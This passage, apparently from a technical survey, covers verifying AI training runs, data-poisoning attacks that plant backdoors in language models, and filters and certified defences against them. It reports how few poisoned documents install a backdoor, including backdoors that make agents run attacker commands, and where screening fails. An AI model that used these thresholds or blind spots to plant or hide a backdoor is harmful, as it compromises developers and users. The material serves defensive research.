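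Undeclared data is harder to catch, since the verifier cannot test examples they don't know about. Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to one segment of a run, either 50% more web text or 5% more computer code. The weights moved unusually far in that segment, and re-running it confirmed the mismatch. Smaller additions could go undetected, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. This is a serious weakness for a defender, because installing a backdoor can take very few altered examples.

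The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the data is not known in advance. It requires the verifier to see the trainer's data, weights and code. Transcripts are also large. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) estimates that each checkpoint of a large model may need terabytes of storage.

### Making the numbers match exactly

The verifier would not need a tolerance if two machines could be made to agree on every bit. *Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a library that performs the operations of training in the same order on every type of hardware. Gensyn, the company behind RepOps, has since used it for a full training run, described in *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026). The run trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using 48 GPUs for about a month. The team also had to fix the order in which the machines combined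 their results, and make the sequence of training data independent of the number of machines.

Anyone can repeat a step of this run on an ordinary computer, including some Apple laptops, and check that the hash of the result matches the published one. This would expose even one undeclared training example if it changed the weights in that step. Training ran at about a fifth of the speed of standard software on the same machines, and hashing the weights after every step slowed it further. RepOps is also proprietary, so auditors currently rely on a library that belongs to the company they are checking.

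An exact match is evidence only about the steps that somebody repeats. The run had roughly 85,000 steps, and the checkpoints published every 100 steps divide it into about 850 stretches. If auditors replayed 85 of these at random, a trainer who had tampered with one stretch would have a 90% chance of escaping detection. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to share the work until they have covered the whole run.

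### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would let a verifier check that a calculation was correct without re-running it or seeing any of the private data used in it.

The trainer first publishes commitments, which are short fingerprints that fix the data and weights without disclosing them. They then write each training step as equations between whole numbers. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, where each entry of the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck can verify a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds. In each round, the trainer sends a short polynomial and the verifier replies with a random number, which halves the number of terms left to check. A false total passes a round only if two different polynomials agree at that random number. The probability of this is at most d/|F|, where d is the polynomial's degree and |F| is the number of values the random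 number can take. |F| is typically around 2²⁵⁴, so this probability is negligible. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, such as exponentials, the trainer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

Producing these proofs is slow. Kaizen, a 2024 system, took 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

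Newer systems handle much larger models by proving only a light form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved one LoRA step on a single training example in 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Making the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds.

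Xia and colleagues ran the same system, now called VeriLoRA, in 2026. Proving one step for a model with 7 billion weights took 38 to 253 seconds, depending on the length of the text, which is 5,000 to 11,000 times as long as the step itself. The longest proof for a model with 13 billion weights took 327 seconds. Checking a proof took 12 to 47 seconds, although Liao and colleagues had reported less than four seconds.

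At the 253-second rate, proving a fine-tuning run of 10,000 long examples, one per step, would take one GPU 29 days, while the fine-tuning itself would take about four minutes. Several GPUs could share the work, so a customer with a strong enough reason could pay for it. But none of the systems that Xia and colleagues list attempts to prove the original training of a large language model.

*zkLLMPoT* proves a model's test result. The trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then picks some texts, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts them. Liang and colleagues estimate that the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, by adding up timings of the separate operations. The time doesn't grow with the length of training because the proof doesn't cover the training. A backdoored model would pass if none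 of the auditor's texts contained the trigger.

A proof can also be unreliable if the software that defines what it proves is flawed. Xia and colleagues altered the weights in a public version of zkLLM, a related system for proving that a model produced an answer, and the proof still passed because the code did not tie the weights' values to the claim.

### Accurate evidence about poisoned data

A replay or a proof, like a signed attestation, can be accurate even when the dataset was poisoned. If an attacker altered some of the data without the trainer's knowledge, an auditor who replayed every step would still get the same weights, and a zero-knowledge proof would still pass.

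Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that AIBoMGen accepts a poisoned dataset if its format is valid, and Donaghy and colleagues do not claim that their audit removes biases from the model. Each approach can show, with varying certainty, that a trainer ran a stated procedure on stated data, but none shows that the data was harmless. A guarantee about how much poisoned data could change a prediction requires different mathematics. Evidence about fine-tuning identifies the original model but doesn't show how that model was trained.

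Even so, good evidence narrows the possible sources of a backdoor. If a verifier can rule out secret changes to the training code, undeclared data and later edits to the weights, any backdoor must have come from the declared data, the declared procedure or the starting model. Gensyn published all of Open-1B's training data, so anyone can search it for poison. A zero-knowledge proof keeps the data secret, so the verifier can confirm that the trainer used the dataset they committed to but cannot inspect it for poison.

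## Screening training data for poison

Hashes and signatures don't reveal poison that was already in a dataset when it was released. A defender who has the data can search it for poison before or during training. The difficulty of the search depends mostly on how few poisoned examples an attacker needs.

### How many documents it takes

Researchers used to describe attacks on pretraining (a language model's first, long round of training on general text) by the share of the data that the attacker controls, such as 0.1%. Bigger models looked safer if attackers needed a fixed share, because 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained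 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and generally gave larger models proportionally more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data to install a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The team measured success by perplexity, which measures how unpredictable text is and is therefore high for gibberish. They counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a successful attack, and the models' perplexity rose by more than 200.

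Fine-tuning gave much the same result. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for an attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples. They suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution. Clean text also almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it probably does little to counteract the poison.

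The study did not test models above 13 billion parameters or backdoors with more complicated behaviour. It also did not establish whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a product. In a small trial on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, further training that targeted the unwanted behaviour reduced the attack success rate to almost zero.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives later training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor survived, but its success rate varied with model size and the type of trigger. With a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request,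 the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, and the smallest did so on 13.1%. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model did so on only 10.5%.

A 0.1% share of 100 billion tokens is about 240 times as much poison as Souly's 250 documents contained. Some attacks still worked at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to Souly's amount. Attacks therefore seem able to survive with very little poison, but the high success rates came with far more.

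The near-constant number of poisoned examples applies to backdoors, not to every kind of poisoning. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text as the share of poison grows. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports a similar pattern for planted comments that favour one name over another, with no trigger. In a model with 65 million weights, the preference shifted by 3 percentage points at a poisoning rate of 0.001% and by 18.6 points at 0.1%. Instruction tuning removed more of this effect in larger models, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for backdoors.

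Researchers designed and tested many filters on datasets with 1% to 10% poison or more. In a corpus of a million documents, 1% is 10,000 documents. An attacker may need only 250, which is well below the level at which those filters have been shown to work.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for poison in the network's internal features, which are the lists of numbers that a late layer computes for each input. The trigger is a very reliable clue to the attacker's label, so the network learns to amplify it, and poisoned images end up some distance from the clean images with the same label. The raw pixels show no such gap. The method has six steps:

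1. Train a network on all the data, poison included.
2. For each label, collect the features R(x) of every example x with that label, and compute their average, R̄.
3. Find the direction v in which these features vary most, using a standard calculation called singular value decomposition.
4. Give each example an outlier score, ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², which is large for examples far from the average in that direction.
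5. Remove the highest-scoring examples. The number removed is 1.5 times the defender's upper estimate of how many are poisoned.
6. Train a new network from scratch on what remains.

In tests on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, this method usually removed all or nearly all of the 250 or 500 poisoned images. In the worst case that Tran and colleagues list, 57 of 250 remained, but the retrained network's attack success rate was only 2%.

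The method assumes that the two groups are far enough apart, and how far is enough depends on the share of poison. Tran and colleagues prove that the outlier test separates them if

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where the μs are the average features of the two groups, σ² is a limit on how much each group varies in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. At 5% poison, the averages must be about 11σ apart. At 0.025%, which is 250 documents in a million, they must be about 155σ apart. The test can work at shorter distances, but the proof no longer covers it.

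It is hard to tell when the test has failed, because it removes its quota from every class, whether or not the class contains poison. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a trial against clean-label poison, with 100 poisoned images among 800. The defence could flag 135 images and was given the class to search, yet for most pairs of classes it flagged no poisoned images. A defender who saw 135 images deleted might have assumed that the poison was gone.

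The spectral signature method also needs labeled data, because it searches for poison one class at a time. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of computer code, but the general text used in pretraining has no classes to search.

### Sifting out a clean subset

Most defences require a small set of clean data, and *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) shows that their performance can depend heavily on that set being entirely clean. One poison detector caught 99.95% of poisoned images when it learned from 100 clean examples, but 3.11% when one of those examples was replaced with a poisoned image.

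Meta-Sift tries to find such a set inside a contaminated dataset. Its premise is that a model trained only on clean examples will do badly on poisoned ones, because the attacker has changed their content, their labels or both. The ideal solution would be to divide the data so that a model trained on one part makes the largest possible errors on the other. Nobody could try every division, so Meta-Sift approximates the answer:

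1. It trains a classifier on the whole dataset for one pass.
2. A second, much smaller network gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, based on the classifier's error on it. A high weight means "probably belongs in the clean part".
3. The two networks take turns. The classifier learns mostly from the high-weight examples, and the small network then adjusts the weights so that the classifier's errors fall mainly on the low-weight ones.
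4. The whole procedure runs several times with different random choices.
5. Each resulting pair of networks scores randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of the images. Meta-Sift averages the scores and keeps the top examples in each class.

On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned, under all twelve attacks that Zeng and colleagues tried. It took about eight minutes.

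Meta-Sift works only if poison is a minority in each class and differs measurably from clean data. An attack that needs very few examples still meets the first condition, so the finding that attacks need a roughly constant number of poisoned examples, regardless of dataset size, weakens Meta-Sift less than it weakens spectral signatures. But Meta-Sift is also less necessary when poison is rare. If 250 documents in a million are poisoned, 1,000 random documents have a 78% chance of containing none of them. Meta-Sift is more useful when poison is plentiful or when one source supplied most of it.

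Meta-Sift can reliably pick out only about 5% of a dataset as clean, which is enough to support another defence but too little to train a good model. If the defender asks for more, poisoned examples start to get in, beginning with those that have correct labels. The defender can't see this in the output and will notice only later, if at all, when a detector that relies on the selected set stops finding anything.

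### Learning too fast

Anti-backdoor learning looks for poisoned examples during training. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, trained networks on data containing nine kinds of backdoor poison. Each time, the error fell much faster on the poisoned examples than on the clean ones, because recognising a trigger is easier than, say, telling cats from dogs. For most of the attacks, the error on the poisoned examples was nearly zero after two passes through the data.

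Some clean images are easy too, so the defender has to widen the gap. For the first 20 of 100 passes, Li and colleagues replace the usual loss ℓ with

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, with γ = 0.5

Training lowers an example's loss as usual while it is above 0.5, but flips the sign of the loss below that threshold, which pushes it up again. Clean examples therefore stay around the threshold, while many poisoned ones fall so quickly that they end up below it anyway. After the 20th pass through the data, the defender sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss as suspected poison.

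For the remaining 80 passes, the network trains normally on the other 99% and in reverse on the suspects, making it worse at predicting their labels. The 99% still contains poison, but all of it links the same trigger to the same label, so unlearning that link on a few examples counteracts the rest. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 7.7%.

The method assumes that the network learns poison unusually fast and that poison makes up much more than 1% of the data. Blended triggers, which spread faintly over the whole image, fit the first assumption less well, and their ASR was still 16% to 25% on the three datasets tested. The second assumption fails badly at low poisoning rates. In the million-document corpus, the suspect pile would hold 10,000 documents, of which at most 250 could be poisoned, so later training would make the model unlearn at least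 9,750 good ones. This would visibly lower clean accuracy, but any backdoor that remained would have no visible symptom.

Pretraining poses another difficulty. Hu and colleagues trained their models on each document only once, so there was no series of 20 passes over which to compare how quickly the models learned different documents.

### Poison that looks like good data

Filters work best when something about an example is visibly wrong. Clean-label poison keeps its correct label, so a filter can only look for the change to the image, which can be too faint to notice. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 people from data-labelling companies to inspect CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of them poisoned. The inspectors missed about 11% of the poisoned images when the attacker had changed both image and label, but over 86% when only the image had changed. They also wrongly flagged 9% of the clean images. The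 photographs are only 32 pixels wide, and people might do better with larger ones. Abbasi and colleagues point out that poison is also harder to detect when the trigger differs from image to image, because the poisoned examples then share no single pattern.

Rare or meaningless words are the easiest text triggers to find because they raise a sentence's perplexity. Perplexity filters tend to miss triggers that read normally, such as a complete, natural sentence, a grammatical construction or a style of writing like biblical English. *SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary medical words, such as "fever", as triggers in a diagnostic model.

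SCOUT, the defence by Afane and colleagues, measures a word's influence rather than how natural it looks. A temporary model scores each training text with and without a given word, and the difference shows how strongly that word pushes the model towards the suspected target label. SCOUT averages this difference over all texts with that label, then deletes those that contain the most influential words. This adds 19% to 32% to the time for one fine-tuning run. Afane and colleagues report that SCOUT detects their medical triggers. However, "fever" is also a legitimate reason for many diagnoses, and deleting texts that contain it could remove real medical knowledge along with the poison.

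The filters developers routinely use to clean web text offer little protection against poison. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran published poison and matching clean text through several of them, and the survival rates never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. A perplexity filter removed some texts with a rare-word trigger, but published data-cleaning pipelines don't include that filter. More specialised tools can fail too. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of three anomaly detectors and a language model judge on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 harmless ones, in which most configurations found none of the poison.

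### The price of a strict filter

Any filter can be made stricter, but it will then discard more good data. Suppose a corpus of a million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and the defender can choose between two settings of a hypothetical filter:

| | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents flagged | 90% | 50% |
| Good documents flagged | 5% | 0.5% |
| Poisoned documents left | 25 | 125 |
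| Good documents discarded | about 50,000 | about 5,000 |

The strict setting discards 222 good documents for each poisoned one it catches. One person working full-time would need about five months to review everything it flags, at one document a minute. The lenient setting discards a tenth as much good data but leaves 125 poisoned documents, which is between the 100 that failed and the 250 that worked in Souly's pretraining experiments. Even the 25 left by the strict setting is not a safe number in general, since other backdoors may need fewer documents, and an attacker who had planted ten times as many would still have 250 left.

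Screening can also discard clean data or reduce accuracy when there is no attack, which is presumably the usual case. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for image-caption pairs that removed 5% to 10% of the data from clean single-source datasets and 20% from a clean dataset that mixed sources, as large training sets nearly always do. Anti-backdoor learning had a milder effect, reducing accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data from 89.1% to 88.4%.

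The number of discarded documents can also understate the harm to the model. An outlier test removes unusual documents, which in a web corpus are likely to include those in rare languages or on specialist subjects, where the model has few other examples to learn from.

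## Proving a limit on what poisoned data can do

In a certified defence, the defender assumes that an attacker can insert, delete or modify a certain number of training examples, and calculates whether any such tampering could change a given prediction. Unlike a filter, this method does not need to identify the poisoned examples.

### Partition and vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed splitting the training data so that a poisoned example can affect only a small part of the system:

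1. A hash function turns each example into a number. With k parts, the remainder after dividing this number by k decides which part the example joins. For images, Levine and Feizi simply add up the pixel values.
2. The defender trains a separate network on each part.
3. Every network votes on each new input, and the class with the most votes wins. If two classes tie, the one with the lower class number wins.

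Inserting or deleting one example changes one part, and therefore at most one vote. This holds only if the hash depends on the example alone. If the defender assigned examples to parts in rotation, inserting one at the start would shift all the others into different parts and could change every vote. Training must also be repeatable, so that an unchanged part always produces the same network. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed.

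The certified radius follows from counting votes. Suppose the winning class c has n_c votes and a rival c′ has n_c′. In the worst case, each inserted or deleted example lets the attacker choose one network's vote. The attacker does best by moving votes from the winner to the rival, because each move closes the gap by two. After r moves the count is n_c − r against n_c′ + r, so the largest safe r is

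r = ⌊ (n_c − max(n_c′ + t)) / 2 ⌋

The maximum is over all rival classes, and t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose 1,000 networks vote on a road sign, with 560 votes for "stop", 240 for "speed limit" and the other 200 spread across other classes. The gap is 320 votes, so moving 160 votes from "stop" to "speed limit" would tie them at 400. If "stop" has the lower class number, it wins the tie and the radius is 160. If "speed limit" has the lower number, the radius is 319/2 rounded down, or 159.

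The radius counts insertions and deletions. Altering an existing example counts as one of each, because the new version may hash into a different part and so affect a second vote. A radius of 160 therefore covers 160 inserted examples but only 80 altered ones.

The defender doesn't need a clean copy of the data to use this result. If networks trained on the actual dataset, including any poison, vote 560 to 240, then training on any dataset within 160 changes of it would give the same answer. That includes the clean dataset if the attacker made no more than 160 changes. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this also protects against backdoors, provided the trigger would not have fooled networks trained on clean data.

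The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each network learns from so little data. Levine and Feizi measured certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the system both classifies correctly and certifies against an attack of a given size. The median radius below is the attack size at which certified accuracy is 50%. The training times are totals for all the networks, which a defender could train in parallel.

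| Dataset | Parts | Clean accuracy | Median radius | Training time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| GTSRB (39,209 German traffic signs) | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| GTSRB | 100 | 55.9% | 4 | 2.7 hours |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 photographs) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
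| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | none | 5 hours |

The radius can never exceed half the number of parts, so a large radius requires many parts. Using many parts works for handwritten digits, which a network can learn from a few dozen examples, but it works badly for CIFAR-10, where 1,000 parts leave each network with about 50 images and the vote is right less than half the time. The best median radius on CIFAR-10, nine insertions or deletions, is far smaller than the 250 or 500 poisoned images that Tran and colleagues used to test spectral signatures on the same dataset.

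The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels. Every network can then learn visual features from all the images, without their labels, and use its own part of the data only to learn which labels match those features. With 1,000 parts, this version reached 89.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a median radius of 392 flipped labels.

Finite Aggregation, from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), refines the method by reusing each example in several networks in a fixed pattern to get larger radii. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) adapts the method to graphs, where examples are linked to each other, by putting each link or label in exactly one part.

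Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, drop the assumption that one flipped label is enough to change a network's vote. They calculate how many flips each network can withstand, then find the fewest flips an attacker needs to change the overall result. Suppose ten networks vote 8 to 2 and the winner also wins ties. The ordinary radius is three, because the attacker has to change four votes. But if changing each vote takes 40 flipped labels, the attack needs 160 flips and the true radius is 159. On CIFAR-10, ten parts certified with this method withstood up to 26.5% more flips in the median than 1,000 parts certified the ordinary way. However, the calculations are exact only for infinitely wide networks, which real networks only approximate.

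### Bounds carried through training

A defender who wants to keep a single network can instead calculate how far poison could have pushed its weights. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) does this by tracking a lower and an upper limit for each weight. The two limits start out equal because the starting weights are fixed. At each training step, the software widens this range to include every value the weight could have reached if an attacker had replaced up to n examples with anything.

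Proving a limit on what poisoned data can do requires limiting the influence of each example. In ordinary training, one strange example can produce an arbitrarily large gradient, the correction that training applies to the weights. Sosnin and colleagues therefore clip each gradient to between −κ and κ.

Take the first step of a run with 100 examples per batch and κ = 1, in which the attacker can replace one example. Training averages the 100 gradients. For any one weight, the worst case is that the attacker removes an example with a gradient of −1 and inserts one with a gradient of +1. The sum then changes by 2, so the average changes by at most

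2/100 = 0.02

If the learning rate, which scales each correction, is 0.1, the weight itself moves by at most 0.002.

At the next step, the gradients of the other 99 examples become intervals too, because they depend on the weights, which are now uncertain. Interval arithmetic also ignores how quantities depend on each other. For example, if a weight is between −1 and 1 and its gradient equals the weight itself, training with a learning rate of 0.1 shrinks the weight by 10% per step, so the true range after one step is −0.9 to 0.9. But interval arithmetic allows a weight of 1 to have a gradient of −1, so it gives a range of −1.1 to 1.1. After 100 steps, the true range is less than 0.0001 wide, but the calculated one is over 27,000 wide.

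Two simplifications add to the width by letting the attacker replace different examples for each weight, and n examples in every batch instead of n in total. The resulting limits are valid but pessimistic. Mohgaonkar and colleagues say they can become useless within a few training steps, especially with more than two classes. Sosnin and colleagues found that meaningful guarantees often need larger batches or fewer passes through the data.

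After training, the software calculates the range of scores each class could receive for a given input. If the predicted class's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other class, no allowed poison could have changed the prediction.

The method works best when there is little training to track. In one experiment, Sosnin and colleagues took a small network that already classified retinal scans as normal or abnormal, and retrained only its last layer to handle a new disease. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them showing that disease. Certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy as long as an attacker could mislabel fewer than 600 scans per batch. The results were much weaker against backdoors, where the attacker also alters the input at test time. Allowing pixel changes of 0.009 pushed certified accuracy below 50%, even with no poisoned data.

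The calculation typically less than doubles the training time. On MNIST with flipped labels, it took a few seconds, compared with an estimated 20 hours for 3,000 partition-and-vote networks. (Levine and Feizi's own timings suggest about 8 hours, plus the time to learn the shared features.) But partition and vote gave stronger guarantees in every case Sosnin and colleagues tested.

### Exact answers for very small models

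More precise calculations can narrow the intervals, but they take much longer. In a test with 128 data points, ten weights and one flipped label, the intervals had a total width of 340 after two seconds of calculation. A program that described the whole training run exactly reduced this to 15, but took 54 minutes.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, also include the final test in the program, so they don't need intervals around the finished weights. A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, for example, a variable is 1 if the attacker altered a particular training example and 0 if not. A solver searches for the most damaging change while proving an upper limit on the damage any change could do. When the damage it has found equals that limit, the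 defender has the exact worst case.

Each model in this work is a single linear layer, far simpler than a modern neural network. The three training sets have 80, 100 and 320 examples. With an hour per problem, the solver could prove the exact worst case on the 100-example set only for five or fewer flipped labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100 and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. Solvers can rule out large groups of these at once, but the problem still grows very quickly. If time runs out, the upper limit on the damage is still valid but less precise.

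The exact method is impractical for protecting real products, but its answers show how much precision the faster methods lose. On these small problems, existing interval and relaxation methods certified 0% of test predictions. Both the interval method and the exact one assume fixed starting weights and a fixed data order, so a certificate applies to only one training run.

### Differential privacy

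Differential privacy was originally a way to protect the people whose records are in a dataset. It applies to training procedures that involve randomness. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means that no single training example, whether a patient's record or an attacker's poison, makes much difference to the finished model. DP-SGD, the usual way to train neural networks with this property, clips each example's gradient and adds random noise to the sum.

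*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) derives a limit on poisoning from differential privacy. An attacker who alters k examples turns the clean dataset into the poisoned one in k steps, each changing one example. If δ is zero, each step can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most e^ε, so k steps can multiply it by at most e^(kε).

Suppose the random noise in training gives a network trained on clean data a 5% chance of misreading a particular sign. If ε is 0.1, ten poisoned examples can raise this chance to at most 14%, and 20 can raise it to at most 37%. With 30, the limit passes 100%, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out. If δ isn't zero, the formula in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) also multiplies δ by (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1), where k is the number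 of poisoned examples. For 20 poisoned examples, this factor is about 61.

Ma and colleagues also attacked private training procedures. The attacks worked when the attacker could poison enough examples, but the procedures resisted them better than the theory predicted. The theory may underestimate this resistance, or stronger attacks may exist.

*Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (2023) contrasts differential privacy, which guarantees an overall measure such as accuracy, with partition and vote, which guarantees each prediction separately. A defender can certify single predictions with differential privacy by estimating how often each answer occurs over many training runs, but this again requires training many networks. The noise added for differential privacy also lowers accuracy, and a smaller ε needs more noise.

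Differential privacy guarantees are easy to combine. A backdoor attacker changes both the training data and the input, and most certificates cover only one of these changes. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) treats training and prediction as two random steps and calculates one guarantee for both. The guarantee covers up to R changes to the training data together with a change of size up to ρ to the input. The method adds random noise to the input and works with either DP-SGD or partition and vote. The experiments use MNIST and CIFAR-10.

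### Certified detection of poisoned examples

A guarantee can also apply to the search for poison. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, start from the observation that attackers make triggers robust. If a tester adds random noise to a poisoned image, the network usually remains confident in the attacker's label, but its confidence in a clean image's label changes more. RPP (Randomized Probability Perturbation) measures this change:

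ΔP(x) = average of ‖p(x) − p(x + noise)‖∞

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities the network outputs for x, and the double bars mean the largest change in any of them. If noise lowers one class's probability from 0.90 to 0.60, and no other class's probability shifts by more, the change is 0.30. For a poisoned image, the probability might fall only from 0.99 to 0.97, a change of 0.02.

The defender first trains a preliminary network briefly on the suspect data. They calculate ΔP for a set of images known to be clean and choose a threshold that only a small share of these values, such as 5%, fall below. Any suspect image whose ΔP is at or below the threshold counts as poisoned. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, turns the chosen share into a limit on the false-alarm rate. Lin and colleagues also derive a condition under which the defense is guaranteed to detect a poisoned image.

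This certificate is weaker than a certified radius, because it covers only poison that meets the condition and does not protect the final model's predictions. It also assumes that the supposedly clean images are clean and come from the same distribution as the training data, and that the preliminary network has already learned the backdoor. Lin and colleagues exclude attacks with several triggers or target labels.

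Real datasets often have far more examples of some classes than others. Most filters don't account for this, but RPP does. Lin and colleagues tested three earlier detectors on versions of MNIST with one large class and nine small ones. When the large class was twice the size of the others, the detectors found 62%, 88% and 99% of the poisoned images. When it was 200 times the size, none found more than 0.1%. RPP evaluates each image separately, so class size affects it less. In tests with ten attacks on five image datasets, it detected poison more accurately than 12 other defences, particularly when the classes were unbalanced.

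### The distance to large language models

Partition and vote is the only one of these methods with results for text generation. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adapts it in two ways. First, all the models have to vote on each token before any of them can continue, because a language model chooses each token partly based on the tokens before it, and one changed token can alter everything that follows. Second, because many changes in wording are harmless, the paper certifies validity, which means that poison cannot produce a specified harmful output, as well as stability, which means that poison cannot change the output at all.

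The largest experiment split 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a model with 1 billion weights on each. The median validity radius was 249, just below the maximum of 250, so the copies were almost unanimous on a typical request. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Training and deploying all 500 copies took less than two hours on one GPU. But an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, and getting the speed back would take far more hardware. Training only the last three layers made the system about six times faster, but cut accuracy to 54% and the median radius to 163.

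For a narrow task like choosing a tool, a certificate with this radius can cover more poisoned examples than a known attack needs. Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 to install a backdoor during fine-tuning. However, the median radius comes from ordinary requests, and the models might agree less on a request that contains a trigger.

Open-ended conversation is much harder to certify. Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 copies each of three models, with 1 to 4 billion weights, on people's preferences between answers. On average, they could guarantee only about the first six tokens of a reply against one change to the data, and half a token or less against nine changes. A run-off between the two leading choices raised this to about eight tokens for one change and about one token for nine. Guarantees against a specified harmful reply covered more tokens: 20 to 25 for one change and eight or nine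 for nine changes.

The vote also helped against attacks far too large for the certificate to cover. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, the highest attack success rate against a single model was 48.9%, and the vote cut that to 5.7%.

None of this work covers pretraining, where Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. A certified radius of 250 requires at least 500 models, even if they all agree. Vassilev and colleagues cite 11 trillion training tokens for a model with 520 billion weights. Divided equally among 500 models, that is 22 billion tokens each, which at the same ratio is enough for a model with only about 1 billion weights. The developer would have to replace one very large model with 500 small ones and run them all for every token. If the attacker planted 1,000 documents, the developer would need at least 2,000 models,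 each with a quarter as much data.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only around N/n poisoned ones, whatever the defence. If this is right, partition and vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible result, as long as its networks learn from as few examples as possible. Fine-tuning for a narrow task can take as few as 100 examples per model, so it may be possible to tolerate a useful number of poisoned examples. The general abilities of a large language model take most of the available text to learn, so n is close to N and very few poisoned examples can be tolerated.

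## Making predictions withstand altered inputs

A network trained on clean data can still misread a photograph that an attacker has altered. Certificates against poisoning do not prevent this, because they guarantee only that poisoned training data could not have changed the network's answer, not that the answer is correct. Training the network on attacked inputs often works but provides no guarantee. To get one, a defender can have the network classify many noisy copies of the input and take the most common answer, or run a program that analyses the network's arithmetic. These guarantees cover only small changes to the input.

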